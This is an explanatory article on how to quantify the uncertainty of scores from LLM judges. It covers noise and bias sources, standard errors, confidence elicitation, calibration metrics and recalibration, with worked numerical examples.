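# Using uncertainty estimates to judge how far to trust LLM evaluations

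## What an LLM judge's score measures and how it can be wrong

A large language model (LLM) judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade another language model's output. It receives a prompt, one or more responses, and instructions on what counts as good, and it returns a score, a pass or fail, or a preference between two responses. Developers average these verdicts over a test set to decide which model or training method is better. The average is meant to estimate how people would judge the same responses, but it can be wrong because of noise, which makes the score vary when the test is repeated, or bias, which shifts it in the same direction every time.

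LLM judges became common because human grading is slow and expensive, and the automatic alternatives work badly on free text. A program can check a multiple-choice answer, but a summary or a piece of advice has no answer key. Older automatic metrics count the words a response shares with a reference text, so they give low scores to good answers that are worded differently. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) credits this result with establishing the case for LLM judges.

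*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation and found LLM judges in under 1% of those from before 2023 and 46% of those from 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period studied. Only 16% of papers in 2025 explicitly validated an LLM judge against people. Even researchers who study uncertainty mostly skip this check. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 91% used some kind of automated judge to decide correctness. Only 23% of those compared the judge with human judgements.

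### Two ways of grading, and what people want from them

In pointwise grading, the judge scores one response without comparing it to others. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary et al., 2024) gave each judge a trivia question, a list of accepted answers and a model's answer, and asked it to reply "correct" or "incorrect". If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model answers "Canberra, I believe", the judge should reply "correct".

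In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. AlpacaEval 2, a widely used test of 805 prompts, compares each model's responses with those of one fixed reference model. The win rate summarizes the results, counting a tie as half a win. A model with two wins, a tie and a loss on four prompts has a win rate of 2.5/4, or 62.5%.

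The trivia test is meant to estimate the share of a model's answers that people would call correct, over all the questions of that kind they might have asked. The judge's score is the share of answers it labelled correct on the questions that happen to be on the test. The two can differ a good deal even when the judge is right most of the time. Suppose people would accept 600 of 1,000 answers, and the judge passes 98% of those 600 and 20% of the 400 wrong ones. The judge's score is then 66.8% instead of 60%. It agrees with people on 91% of the answers but overstates the score by almost 7 points, because most of its errors are wrong answers that it passes.

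Thakur and colleagues found gaps of this size in practice. Judges with over 90% agreement with humans could be more than 10 points off the human score, and even the best-aligned judges were off by up to 5 points. These were 2024 models. Newer models make fewer errors, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

### Six sources of uncertainty

The first source of error is the finite set of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's prompts as a random draw from a much larger population of possible prompts. Sampling error is the variation in score from one draw to another. Rerunning the same prompts does not reveal it, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out, so analysts have to infer it from how much scores vary between prompts. Sampling error is often large. Ayyagari had judges rank ten models on the 500 prompts of the Arena-Hard test. Depending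 on the judge, five to seven of the nine pairs of adjacent models would have remained statistically unresolved even if the judge had given the same verdicts on every repeat.

The graded model also adds randomness, because language models usually pick their words by sampling and so answer the same prompt differently each time. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three sets of responses from each model and graded each set three times. The spread in scores between fresh responses was about 1.6 to 3.1 times the spread between repeated gradings of the same response. That ratio will not hold everywhere. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) found clear response variation in the small model Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench, a test of 80 two-turn questions, but estimated it at zero for two much stronger models.

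Scores also vary because of run-to-run noise, the variation in verdicts when the same judge grades the same item again under the same settings. Setting the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero does not remove this noise. Ayyagari did that and still saw verdicts flip between re-runs, and suspects tiny rounding differences in the way cloud servers batch their computations. In the pointwise scores that *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) analysed, 44.7% of the variance was noise within a question, though this matters much less after averaging over many questions. Some noise still remained in the tests behind *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, where ten re-runs on 200 items per task gave intervals that were narrow compared with the full range of model scores but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models.

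A score can also depend on which judge is chosen and how its instructions are worded. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports an experiment in which three judges graded 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Prompt wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%, but differences in how the judges responded to the wording accounted for another 12.4%.

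Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, also found that the choice of model mattered most, but in their tests the prompt mattered more than Messing's figure suggests. Detailed prompts lowered leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it passes a wrong answer, by 28.9 percentage points. The two results are compatible because Messing's framework requires rewordings that keep the task and the rubric fixed, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff went from a bare instruction to a long one with principles and examples. Rewording an instruction seems fairly safe, but that doesn't extend to changing how much guidance it gives.

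Judge bias is systematic error, which averaging more verdicts does not remove. Leniency is one form, and researchers have also documented biases towards longer responses, responses in particular positions in the prompt, and the judge's own output. In Zhu and colleagues' MT-Bench results, Qwen as a judge put itself level with the best of five models, while the panel of all five judges ranked it last. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) connects the distinction between random and systematic error to measurement theory, the social-science study of how to turn concepts into numbers. Random error is a problem of reliability and systematic error is a problem of validity, so a highly reliable judge can still measure the wrong thing.

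The last source is disagreement among the people whose opinion is supposed to be the standard. This hardly matters for trivia, where human graders in Thakur and colleagues' study matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, but it does matter for questions of taste or offence. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had 10 people rate the sentiment of each sentence in one set and 15 rate the toxicity of each sentence in another. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity. When people disagree like this, "what people would say" has no single value until someone specifies which people to ask and whether to use their majority or their average. Even then, a handful of raters gives only a noisy estimate of that value.

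### The variance of an average score

Suppose a test has n prompts, the model answers each one m times, and the same judge grades each answer r times. If the prompts are independent draws and so are the responses and the repeated verdicts, then:

Variance of the average score = item variance / n + response variance / (n × m) + judge variance / (n × m × r)

Item variance is how much the model's typical score differs from prompt to prompt. Response variance is how much the quality of its answers to one prompt differs, and judge variance is how much repeated verdicts on one answer differ. Each is divided by its number of independent draws, so item variance is divided by n prompts, response variance by n × m answers, and judge variance by n × m × r verdicts. Zhu and colleagues derive almost the same expression for when several different judges grade each answer.

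The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the average that endless repetition of the test would give. With one response and one verdict per prompt, nobody needs to know the three components separately, since the spread of the observed scores already contains all of them. For win-or-lose verdicts the formula reduces to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share of wins. Take a win rate of 55% on 500 prompts. The standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 500) = 0.022, or about 2.2 points. (Ties make it slightly smaller.)

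A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured win rate, here about 4.4 points, so it runs from 50.6% to 59.4%. If researchers repeated the evaluation many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the long-run win rate. The model is probably ahead of its opponent in the judge's verdicts, but the size of its lead is quite unclear.

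The table shows the effect of collecting more verdicts, assuming an item variance of 0.10, a response variance of 0.10 and a judge variance of 0.05. These figures are invented and chosen to add up to roughly the total in the example. The last three rows all use 2,000 verdicts.

| Prompts (n) | Responses per prompt (m) | Verdicts per response (r) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
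| 500 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 points | ± 4.4 |
| 500 | 1 | 4 | 2.1 points | ± 4.0 |
| 500 | 4 | 1 | 1.7 points | ± 3.3 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 points | ± 2.2 |

More prompts shrink all three terms. More responses per prompt shrink the response and judge terms, and more verdicts per response shrink only the judge term. With these figures, even an unlimited number of verdicts on the same 500 responses could not bring the standard error below 2.0 points. Repeated verdicts are therefore a poor way to make an average more precise, but they are still useful when new prompts are scarce or when the question is about one particular response.

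An easy mistake is to treat the 2,000 verdicts in the second row as independent observations, which gives a standard error of 1.1 points instead of the correct 2.1. Miller's remedy is to average the scores within each prompt first and then compute the standard error from the n averages. Prompts can also come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test built this way, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

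None of this is difficult, yet most published evaluations leave it out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers presenting LLM benchmarks between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu et al., 2026) found that papers using human graders for long-form text also very rarely report statistical confidence.

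### Why bias is missing from the formula

Variance measures how far a score scatters around its own long-run average, so it does not include bias. If a judge adds 3 points to every score, the long-run average rises by 3 points and the scatter stays the same. The expected squared error relative to the truth is the variance plus the square of the bias, and more data reduces only the variance.

Suppose the 55% win rate came from such a judge, and people would have put it at 52%. With 500 prompts, the interval of 50.6% to 59.4% includes 52%, but with 10,000 prompts it narrows to between 54% and 56% and no longer does. Collecting more prompts narrows the interval without correcting the judge's error, so the interval becomes more likely to exclude the right answer.

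A judge's harshness or leniency can be treated as bias or as noise. It is a fixed bias for someone who has settled on that judge, but a further source of variance for someone who regards the judge as one of several they might have used. Zhu and colleagues take the second view and add a variance term that depends on the number of judges but not on the number of prompts. With a single judge drawn from their panel of five, this term made up more than 94% of the variance of an MT-Bench score. Messing likewise found that ordinary standard errors were 53–70% too small once judge choice and prompt wording counted as part of the uncertainty, and that the ordinary intervals missed the target more often as the number of items grew.

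Averaging over a panel evens out differences between its members, but a bias they all share remains in the average, and comparing the judges with each other can't detect it. Such a bias could have inflated one of the more reassuring results about current judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report that ten recent models averaged 96.5% accuracy when grading answers to very hard exam questions with the right answer supplied. But for 553 of the 600 items, the label treated as correct came from the judges' own near-unanimous vote, so an error shared by nearly all the judges would have counted as a success.

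When a judge compares two models, a bias that affects both equally cancels out, but one that favours the model with longer answers looks exactly like a real difference. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated significance tests on raw judge scores and found too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest when the judge and humans agreed almost perfectly, probably because a very consistent judge produces little noise, so even a small bias is statistically significant. Detecting such a bias requires information from outside the judge, which in practice means having people grade some of the same items and using their labels to correct the score.

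## Measuring a judge's confidence in one verdict, and testing whether it is deserved

The standard error of an average score doesn't show which of the verdicts behind it are wrong. To look for those, a developer needs a measure of how sure the judge is of each verdict. If a judge is right on 95% of the verdicts it gives 95% confidence and on 60% of those it gives 60%, its confidence is calibrated, and people can spend their time checking the doubtful verdicts. Getting a confidence number from a language model is easy, but finding out whether it reflects the judge's accuracy is harder, because a judge can be very sure of a biased verdict.

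### Four ways to get a confidence number

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. When the verdict is a single token such as "A" or "B", its probability can serve as the judge's confidence. With logits l_A and l_B for the two options:

p(A) = e^(l_A) / (e^(l_A) + e^(l_B))

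If the logit for A is 2 higher than the logit for B, the judge prefers A with 88% confidence. The model computes the probabilities anyway, but reading them requires either public model weights or a provider that shares them. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's interfaces among those that don't return them. However, Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) read token probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o for *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations*, so access may depend on the model.

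Token probability is a poor measure of confidence when the judge writes out its reasoning first, as many current judges do. That reasoning usually determines the verdict before the judge reaches the verdict token, so the token's probability is close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. In Xie and colleagues' pairwise tests, Llama-3-70B's average confidence rose from 0.791 to 0.999 when it reasoned first.

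The probability also depends on which response appears first. Suppose a judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when A comes second. Either number alone suggests a clear preference, but the average, 0.6, suggests only a slight one. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) averages over both orders, which takes two calls instead of one, and converts the result to an entropy, which is highest at 0.5 and zero at certainty. This measure was better calibrated than the standard ones and better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

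A simpler option is to ask the judge to state its confidence in its answer. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) asked judges to pick the better of two responses and attach a confidence from 0 to 100. This works with any model that returns text, and it is cheap. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, it cost 1.7 times as much as asking for a label alone. But models reuse the same few numbers. When Qwen3-32B classified the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, it used only eight different confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers, so these values can't separate the more reliable half of its answers from the less reliable half.

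Merdjanovska and colleagues get finer values by using the probabilities of the digits. If the model gives a 70% probability to a first digit of 9 and 30% to an 8, they count the tens as 87 instead of 90. On each of four tasks, this raised the number of distinct values from at most 12 to at least 630, but it again requires token probabilities. Some judges also fail to give a usable number. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, found that this happened in up to 21% of replies from one small judge, and that the rate varied between 2% and 11% when they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning.

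Another method that needs no access to probabilities is to ask for the same verdict several times at a temperature above zero and take the share of answers that match the most common one. If eight answers out of ten prefer A, the confidence is 80%. Ten answers cost ten times as much as one, but fewer answers give a very coarse measure of confidence. With four answers per item, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that agreement was the worst of the methods they tried at separating right answers from wrong ones.

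The main weakness of measuring confidence by agreement between repeated answers is that it detects run-to-run noise but not bias, and collecting more answers would not fix this. A judge that always prefers the longer response will have a confidence of 100% even when that preference makes its verdict wrong.

In *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024) test how easily a judge changes its verdict when given arguments for other options. They first have the judge write an assessment supporting each option, telling it to be convinced that the option is correct. They then put each assessment back into the prompt as if it were the judge's own honest analysis, and the judge chooses a final answer. They record the probabilities of these answers in a table, which they call a confusion matrix, with a row for each option and a column for each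 assessment.

With invented numbers, a pass-or-fail verdict might give this:

| Probability of answering | After arguing for "pass" | After arguing for "fail" | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pass" | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| "Fail" | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

This judge still chooses "pass" after writing a case against it. If the probability of "pass" had dropped to 0.10 in the second column, the row averages would have been close to 0.5, and the judge would have been following whatever it had just written. The method labels a verdict low uncertainty if exactly one row average reaches a chosen threshold and that row matches the judge's original choice. It labels all other verdicts high uncertainty.

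The method needs token probabilities, despite the "black-box" in the paper's title. For n options, it also takes n calls for the assessments and n² for the table, which comes to 6 calls for pass or fail and 30 for a five-point scale. The results varied by task. When Llama-3-70B judged whether answers were truthful, it agreed with the human labels 78% of the time overall, 91% of the time on low-uncertainty verdicts and 50% on the rest. On summaries of news articles, the low-uncertainty label barely helped to identify correct verdicts, since 26% of the verdicts with that label were right, compared with 25% overall.

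In some other tests, every verdict labelled low-uncertainty was right, but few verdicts received that label. The two smaller judges gave it to less than 5% of cases on three of the five datasets. Wagner and colleagues also tuned the threshold for each dataset and model, so the results are probably better than they would be on a new task.

### How sure judges are

Xie and colleagues' study, presented at ICLR 2025, used token probabilities to compare nine judges. Six were general models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3-70B, Llama-2-70B and Qwen2-72B. The other three, PandaLM-7B and two sizes of Prometheus 2, had extra training as judges. The judges graded responses from Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B to the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench and the 170 instructions of the PandaLM test set. They scored individual responses from 0 to 9, but only those from Llama-2-7B. When comparing pairs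 of responses, they saw each pair in both orders.

On MT-Bench, the six general judges had an average confidence of 0.654 in pointwise grading and 0.797 in pairwise comparison. On PandaLM, the averages were 0.652 and 0.850. Xie and colleagues suggest that a second response gives the judge something to compare the first one against. They may be right, but some of the gap probably comes from the number of options, which was ten in pointwise grading and only three in pairwise comparison. A judge undecided between a 6 and a 7 has low confidence in either score but little doubt about the response's quality.

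Individual judges differed much more than that. In pointwise grading on MT-Bench, GPT-4o's average confidence was 0.417 and Llama-2-70B's was 0.953. Llama-2-70B gave an average score of 7.9, compared with 6.5 across all six judges. Xie and colleagues suspect that it favoured its own family, since it was grading a smaller Llama-2 model. But it graded no other family in these tests, so it may give any model high scores with high confidence.

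The specially trained judges varied in confidence at least as much. In pairwise comparison on MT-Bench, the Prometheus models, which write their reasoning first, averaged 0.97 and 0.99, while PandaLM averaged about 0.6. Xie and colleagues also repeated the pairwise test for the general judges with the other simple methods. Stated confidence averaged 0.773 and agreement among ten answers averaged 0.786, so the overall level of confidence barely depended on how they measured it.

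Llama-2 is from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, so their confidence levels can't be assumed to hold for current models. A more lasting lesson is that low confidence need not mean poor judgement. On a separate set of 220 comparisons labelled by people, GPT-4o was the best judge and Llama-2-70B was among the worst.

Xie and colleagues built that set, which is about the 2024 Olympics, to test a different use of confidence. Their judge, ConfiLM, is given the confidence of the models it grades. They averaged the token probabilities of each response, translated the average into a phrase such as "highly confident", and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 694 human-labelled comparisons that included these phrases. They hoped that a model would assign lower probabilities to its words when it made things up. In one example, a news report with the wrong match date had an average probability of 0.715, compared with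 0.865 for a report with the right date. ConfiLM detected the error, which GPT-4o missed.

ConfiLM reached an F1 score of 0.621 on the 220 comparisons. (F1 combines the share of the judge's picks that are right with the share of right picks it finds, and 1 is perfect.) The same model fine-tuned without the phrases reached 0.582. The paper gives no interval for this 3.9-point gain, but treating F1 as accuracy gives a rough one. Each score then has a standard error of about √(0.6 × 0.4 / 220) = 0.033. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 0.033 × √2 = 0.047, and the 95% interval would be 3.9 ± 9.2 points.

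That is too pessimistic, because both judges graded the same items, and items that both got right or both got wrong add no noise to the difference. If exactly one judge was right on 20% of the items, the interval narrows to about ± 5.9 points. It would exclude zero only if that share were below about 9%, which seems unlikely for two judges whose F1 scores on the mathematics items were 0.51 and 0.33. The 220 comparisons also come from only 50 instructions, which makes the true uncertainty larger.

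There are other reasons to treat ConfiLM as weak evidence for this idea, though the idea may still be a good one. Xie and colleagues chose ConfiLM's training settings by its score on these same 220 items. When they retrained both versions on 600 examples, the gain on the Olympic items was similar (0.577 against 0.535), but there was no gain on 94 held-out items resembling the training data (0.581 against 0.585). Giving ConfiLM the confidence as numbers instead of phrases lowered its score to 0.505, which is worse than giving it no confidence information. Four of the six general judges also did worse when they received the phrases in their prompts without fine-tuning.

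### How to test confidence

Testing a judge's confidence requires a human-labelled set or questions with known answers, to show which verdicts are right. The usual chart is a reliability diagram, which groups the verdicts into bins (often ten) by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the judge is calibrated and below it if the judge is overconfident.

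Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n is the number of verdicts and n_b is the number in bin b. The Brier score skips the bins and compares each confidence c with the outcome z, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

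Brier score = average of (c − z)²

Lower is better for both. The expected Brier score is lowest when the judge's confidence equals the verdict's true chance of being right. If that chance is q and the confidence is c, the expected score is (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures whether right verdicts get higher confidence than wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counted as half. It is 0.5 if confidence is useless for telling right verdicts from wrong ones and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

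Suppose a judge scores ten responses from 1 to 5, and a verdict is right if it matches the human score. The judge is 95% confident in five verdicts, four of which are right, and 85% confident in the other five, one of which is right. Its average confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 50%, so it is badly overconfident. The gaps between confidence and accuracy in the two bins are 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 and 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.40.

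Yet the judge ranks its verdicts quite well. Pairing each of the 5 right verdicts with each of the 5 wrong ones gives 25 pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 16 pairs, the wrong verdict has the higher confidence in 1, and the two tie in 8. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80. A user would be right to trust the 95% group more than the 85% group, even while ignoring the percentages themselves.

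The table compares the judge's own numbers with two replacements: the true accuracy of each group, and the overall accuracy for every verdict.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85%, as the judge gave them | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 50% for every verdict | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The last row shows a known weakness of ECE. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy has a calibration error of zero but gives right and wrong answers the same score, so a low ECE is not enough to show that confidence is useful. The Brier score distinguishes the two replacements because it rewards both calibration and separation, but it can't show whether a judge lacks calibration or separation. It makes sense to report all three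 measures.

ECE also depends on the number of bins, and it needs a fair amount of data. The accuracy in a bin of 25 verdicts can have a standard error of 10 percentage points, so even a perfectly calibrated judge will show gaps between confidence and accuracy. Because ECE averages the absolute gaps, these chance gaps raise it instead of cancelling out.

### Most judges are overconfident

Tian and colleagues tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 response pairs in which one response is correct and the other contains a subtle error. They measured confidence in up to three ways: the judge's stated confidence, agreement among ten answers, and token probability. The table shows five of the judges. Accuracy is from the test of stated confidence, and ECE is in percentage points.

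| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, ten answers | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 16 | 18 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 | 35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 | 47 | 45 |

Claude Sonnet 4 shows how agreement can mislead. It was right on 64% of pairs with either method, and an ECE of 35 points at that accuracy means its ten answers must have agreed almost every time, including when they were wrong. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did better, partly because they were right more often, which left less room for overconfidence.

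Some of Tian and colleagues' other results are hard to interpret. Mistral-Nemo was right on only 20% of pairs and GPT-4.1-nano on 27%, where random guessing would give 50%. Tian and colleagues don't explain why. If they counted unusable replies as errors, for example, part of the weakest judges' overconfidence comes from the scoring.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared stated and token-based probabilities on 490 pairs of responses. When the token probability that response A was better exceeded 0.8, it averaged 0.98, but A won only 61% of those comparisons. Stated probabilities in the same range averaged 0.88, and A won 76%. Across all bins, the average error was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Stated probabilities were also better calibrated for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o in the table and in Merdjanovska and colleagues' classification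 tests, but DeepSeek-R1 shows the reverse. For judges without special treatment, stated confidence seems more reliable, but not by enough to make testing it unnecessary.

How overconfident a judge looks also depends on how hard the test is. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested several judges that reason before giving a verdict, including J1-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for judging. Its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.263 on JudgeBench and 0.007 on RewardBench, an easier set. A judge that gives 95% confidence to nearly every verdict looks calibrated on any test where it is right 95% of the time. A good result on an easy public test is therefore no reason to trust the same judge's confidence on harder material.

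Newer models can be much better at stating how confident they are, at least when they answer questions themselves. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-way multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model that guesses and reports 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. But five of the 15 models did worse than guessing at 25% confidence, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was one of the newer ones. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but scored 0.121 at high effort.

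It is unclear how far this carries over to judging. A model that can flag when it is guessing at a colour may still fail to flag that it is favouring the longer of two essays. Studies of judges also lag behind model releases. The newest proprietary judge that Afrin and Shihab tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is well behind the flagship models of late 2026.

### What recalibration can fix

If a judge's confidence is consistently too high, a developer can correct it with a formula fitted to a human-labelled set. The common formulas work on the log-odds of the confidence, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), and turn the result back into a probability with the inverse function σ. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T:

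new confidence = σ(logit(c) / T)

With T = 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81% and one of 85% becomes 70%. Platt scaling has two numbers to fit, a and b:

new confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

This is more flexible. Temperature scaling can pull confidence towards 50% but never across it, so it could not have repaired the judge in the ten-verdict example. Platt scaling with a = 2.29 and b = −5.36 turns 95% into 80% and 85% into 20%, as in the second row of that table. (Fitting two numbers to ten verdicts and then testing on the same ten would of course prove nothing.)

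Neither formula changes how the verdicts rank by confidence as long as T and a are positive, so AUROC stays the same. Recalibration can correct confidence scores that are too high across all verdicts, but it can't help a judge whose scores are just as high for wrong verdicts as for right ones.

Afrin and Shihab had 13 judges state the probability that an answer was correct, on eight tasks ranging from arithmetic to code. For the eight small open models in their main test, the average Brier score was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50%. Temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labelled items from the task at hand lowered the Brier score to about 0.24 and left AUROC at 0.61. That is a large improvement in Brier score, but it only makes these judges about as good as always answering 50%.

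Borrowing a formula from another task was risky. Platt scaling fitted on another task made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases, whereas temperature scaling fitted on the 16 local labels did so in 9%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, borrowed Platt scaling raised the Brier score from 0.232 to about 0.28, while Platt scaling fitted on the local labels lowered it to about 0.18. Each task had only 40 items, so the individual results are noisy, but local labels still had the advantage when Afrin and Shihab repeated the test with answers from a different model.

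They also prove that unlabelled data can't replace these labels. Imagine two tasks that look identical to the judge, except that its verdicts are right 25% of the time on one and 75% on the other. Without labels, any method has to assign the same confidence to both, so it will be at least 25 points off on one of them.

A stronger remedy extracts new information from the judge. Radharapu and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the judge's internal activations at the last token to predict whether a verdict is correct. This requires access to the model's internals and thousands of labelled examples, but only one run of the judge per verdict. On JudgeBench, which they kept out of the training data, the probe cut J1-Llama-8B's ECE from 0.263 to 0.135 and that of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge from 0.107 to 0.059. It did worse than stated confidence on the easier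 RewardBench, because training had made its estimates cautious and these judges were nearly always correct on that benchmark.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report a similar gain with a more recent model. Qwen3.8-27B judged whether 25,600 answers to mathematics problems were correct, without seeing the reference answers. Its token probabilities had an ECE of 0.141 even after averaging over both orders of the options and recalibrating on 1,024 labelled answers. A version with a specially trained output layer, recalibrated with the same labels, reached 0.074. (The authors' own company built that version.)

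The labelled answers came from models other than the one being judged, and the correction worked less well on harder problems. On problems that the graded model mostly failed, the better version gave an average probability of 0.28 that an answer was correct, when only 17% were. It is probably best to repeat the recalibration whenever the graded models or the prompts change much.

### Confidence that looks calibrated but doesn't add up

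Calibration compares confidence with outcomes, on average, over one set of items, but it does not test whether the confidence numbers are consistent with one another. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, workshop paper, July 2026) tests this with two-step questions such as "In which country was the director of *Jaws* born?" Answering correctly for the right reason requires knowing in which country Steven Spielberg was born. A coherent model should therefore be at least as confident about the second step, once it has the director's name, as about the whole question.

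The model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, was less confident in 31% of cases. Its confidence was measured by the agreement among 16 answers, the best calibrated of the three measures tested. Stated confidence broke the rule in only 4.9% of cases, but the stated numbers were nearly always close to 100%, whether the answer was right or wrong, so they had little chance to contradict each other. Interventions that reduced the calibration error did not remove the contradictions.

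Some of the contradictions may just be noise, because a share of 16 answers has a standard error of up to 12.5 points. Even the best of the three measures was not well calibrated, with an error of 0.25 on a scale similar to ECE. Whatever the exact numbers, a model can be perfectly calibrated and still give inconsistent confidences. If it is right 70% of the time and always gives 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but it also gives 70% to each of two answers that can't both be true.

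Matta and colleagues tested question answering rather than judging, but a judge's probabilities can be inconsistent in the same way, and checking for this takes no human labels. A judge should not give a higher probability that a response is "accurate and well written" than that it is "accurate", and its probabilities should not depend on the order of the responses. Suppose a judge always gives the first response a 70% chance of being better. It then gives A 70% in one order and B 70% in the other, which adds up to 140% instead of 100%. If A is better in 70% of such comparisons, the judge looks perfectly calibrated when A comes first, but its probability for A is 40 points too low when B comes first.

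## What the full distribution of judgements reveals

Confidence describes only the verdict a judge chooses. A judge that scores responses from 1 to 5 also gives some probability to the other four scores. If it is 60% sure of a 4, the remaining 40% could be on a 5 or on a 1, which makes a large difference to how good the response probably is. The probabilities of all the possible verdicts on an item form its judgement distribution. Most evaluations keep only the most likely score, called the mode, and discard the rest.

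A developer can get the distribution from token probabilities, as with a choice between "A" and "B". They read the probabilities of "1" to "5" at the point where the judge would write its score, then divide each by their total. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) also adds up the probabilities of all tokens that express the same verdict, such as "Yes" and "YES".

A sampled verdict reduces the resulting probability to a yes or no. That is enough to count how many answers pass but not to rank them, since all passing answers tie. The interface can also limit the choice of scale. The commercial interface that *Auditing the Judge* examines returns only the 20 most likely tokens, which is enough for a five-point scale but can cut off part of a 100-point one.

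### Mean, mode and risk

Suppose a judge gives response A a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4. It gives response B a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. For both responses, the most likely score is 4, with probability 0.6, so an evaluation that keeps only that score and its probability would treat them as equal.

The mean weights each score by its probability. For A it is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, and for B it is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4. The standard deviation, which measures the spread around the mean, is √(0.6 × 1.2² + 0.4 × 1.8²) = 1.47 for A and √(0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.49 for B.

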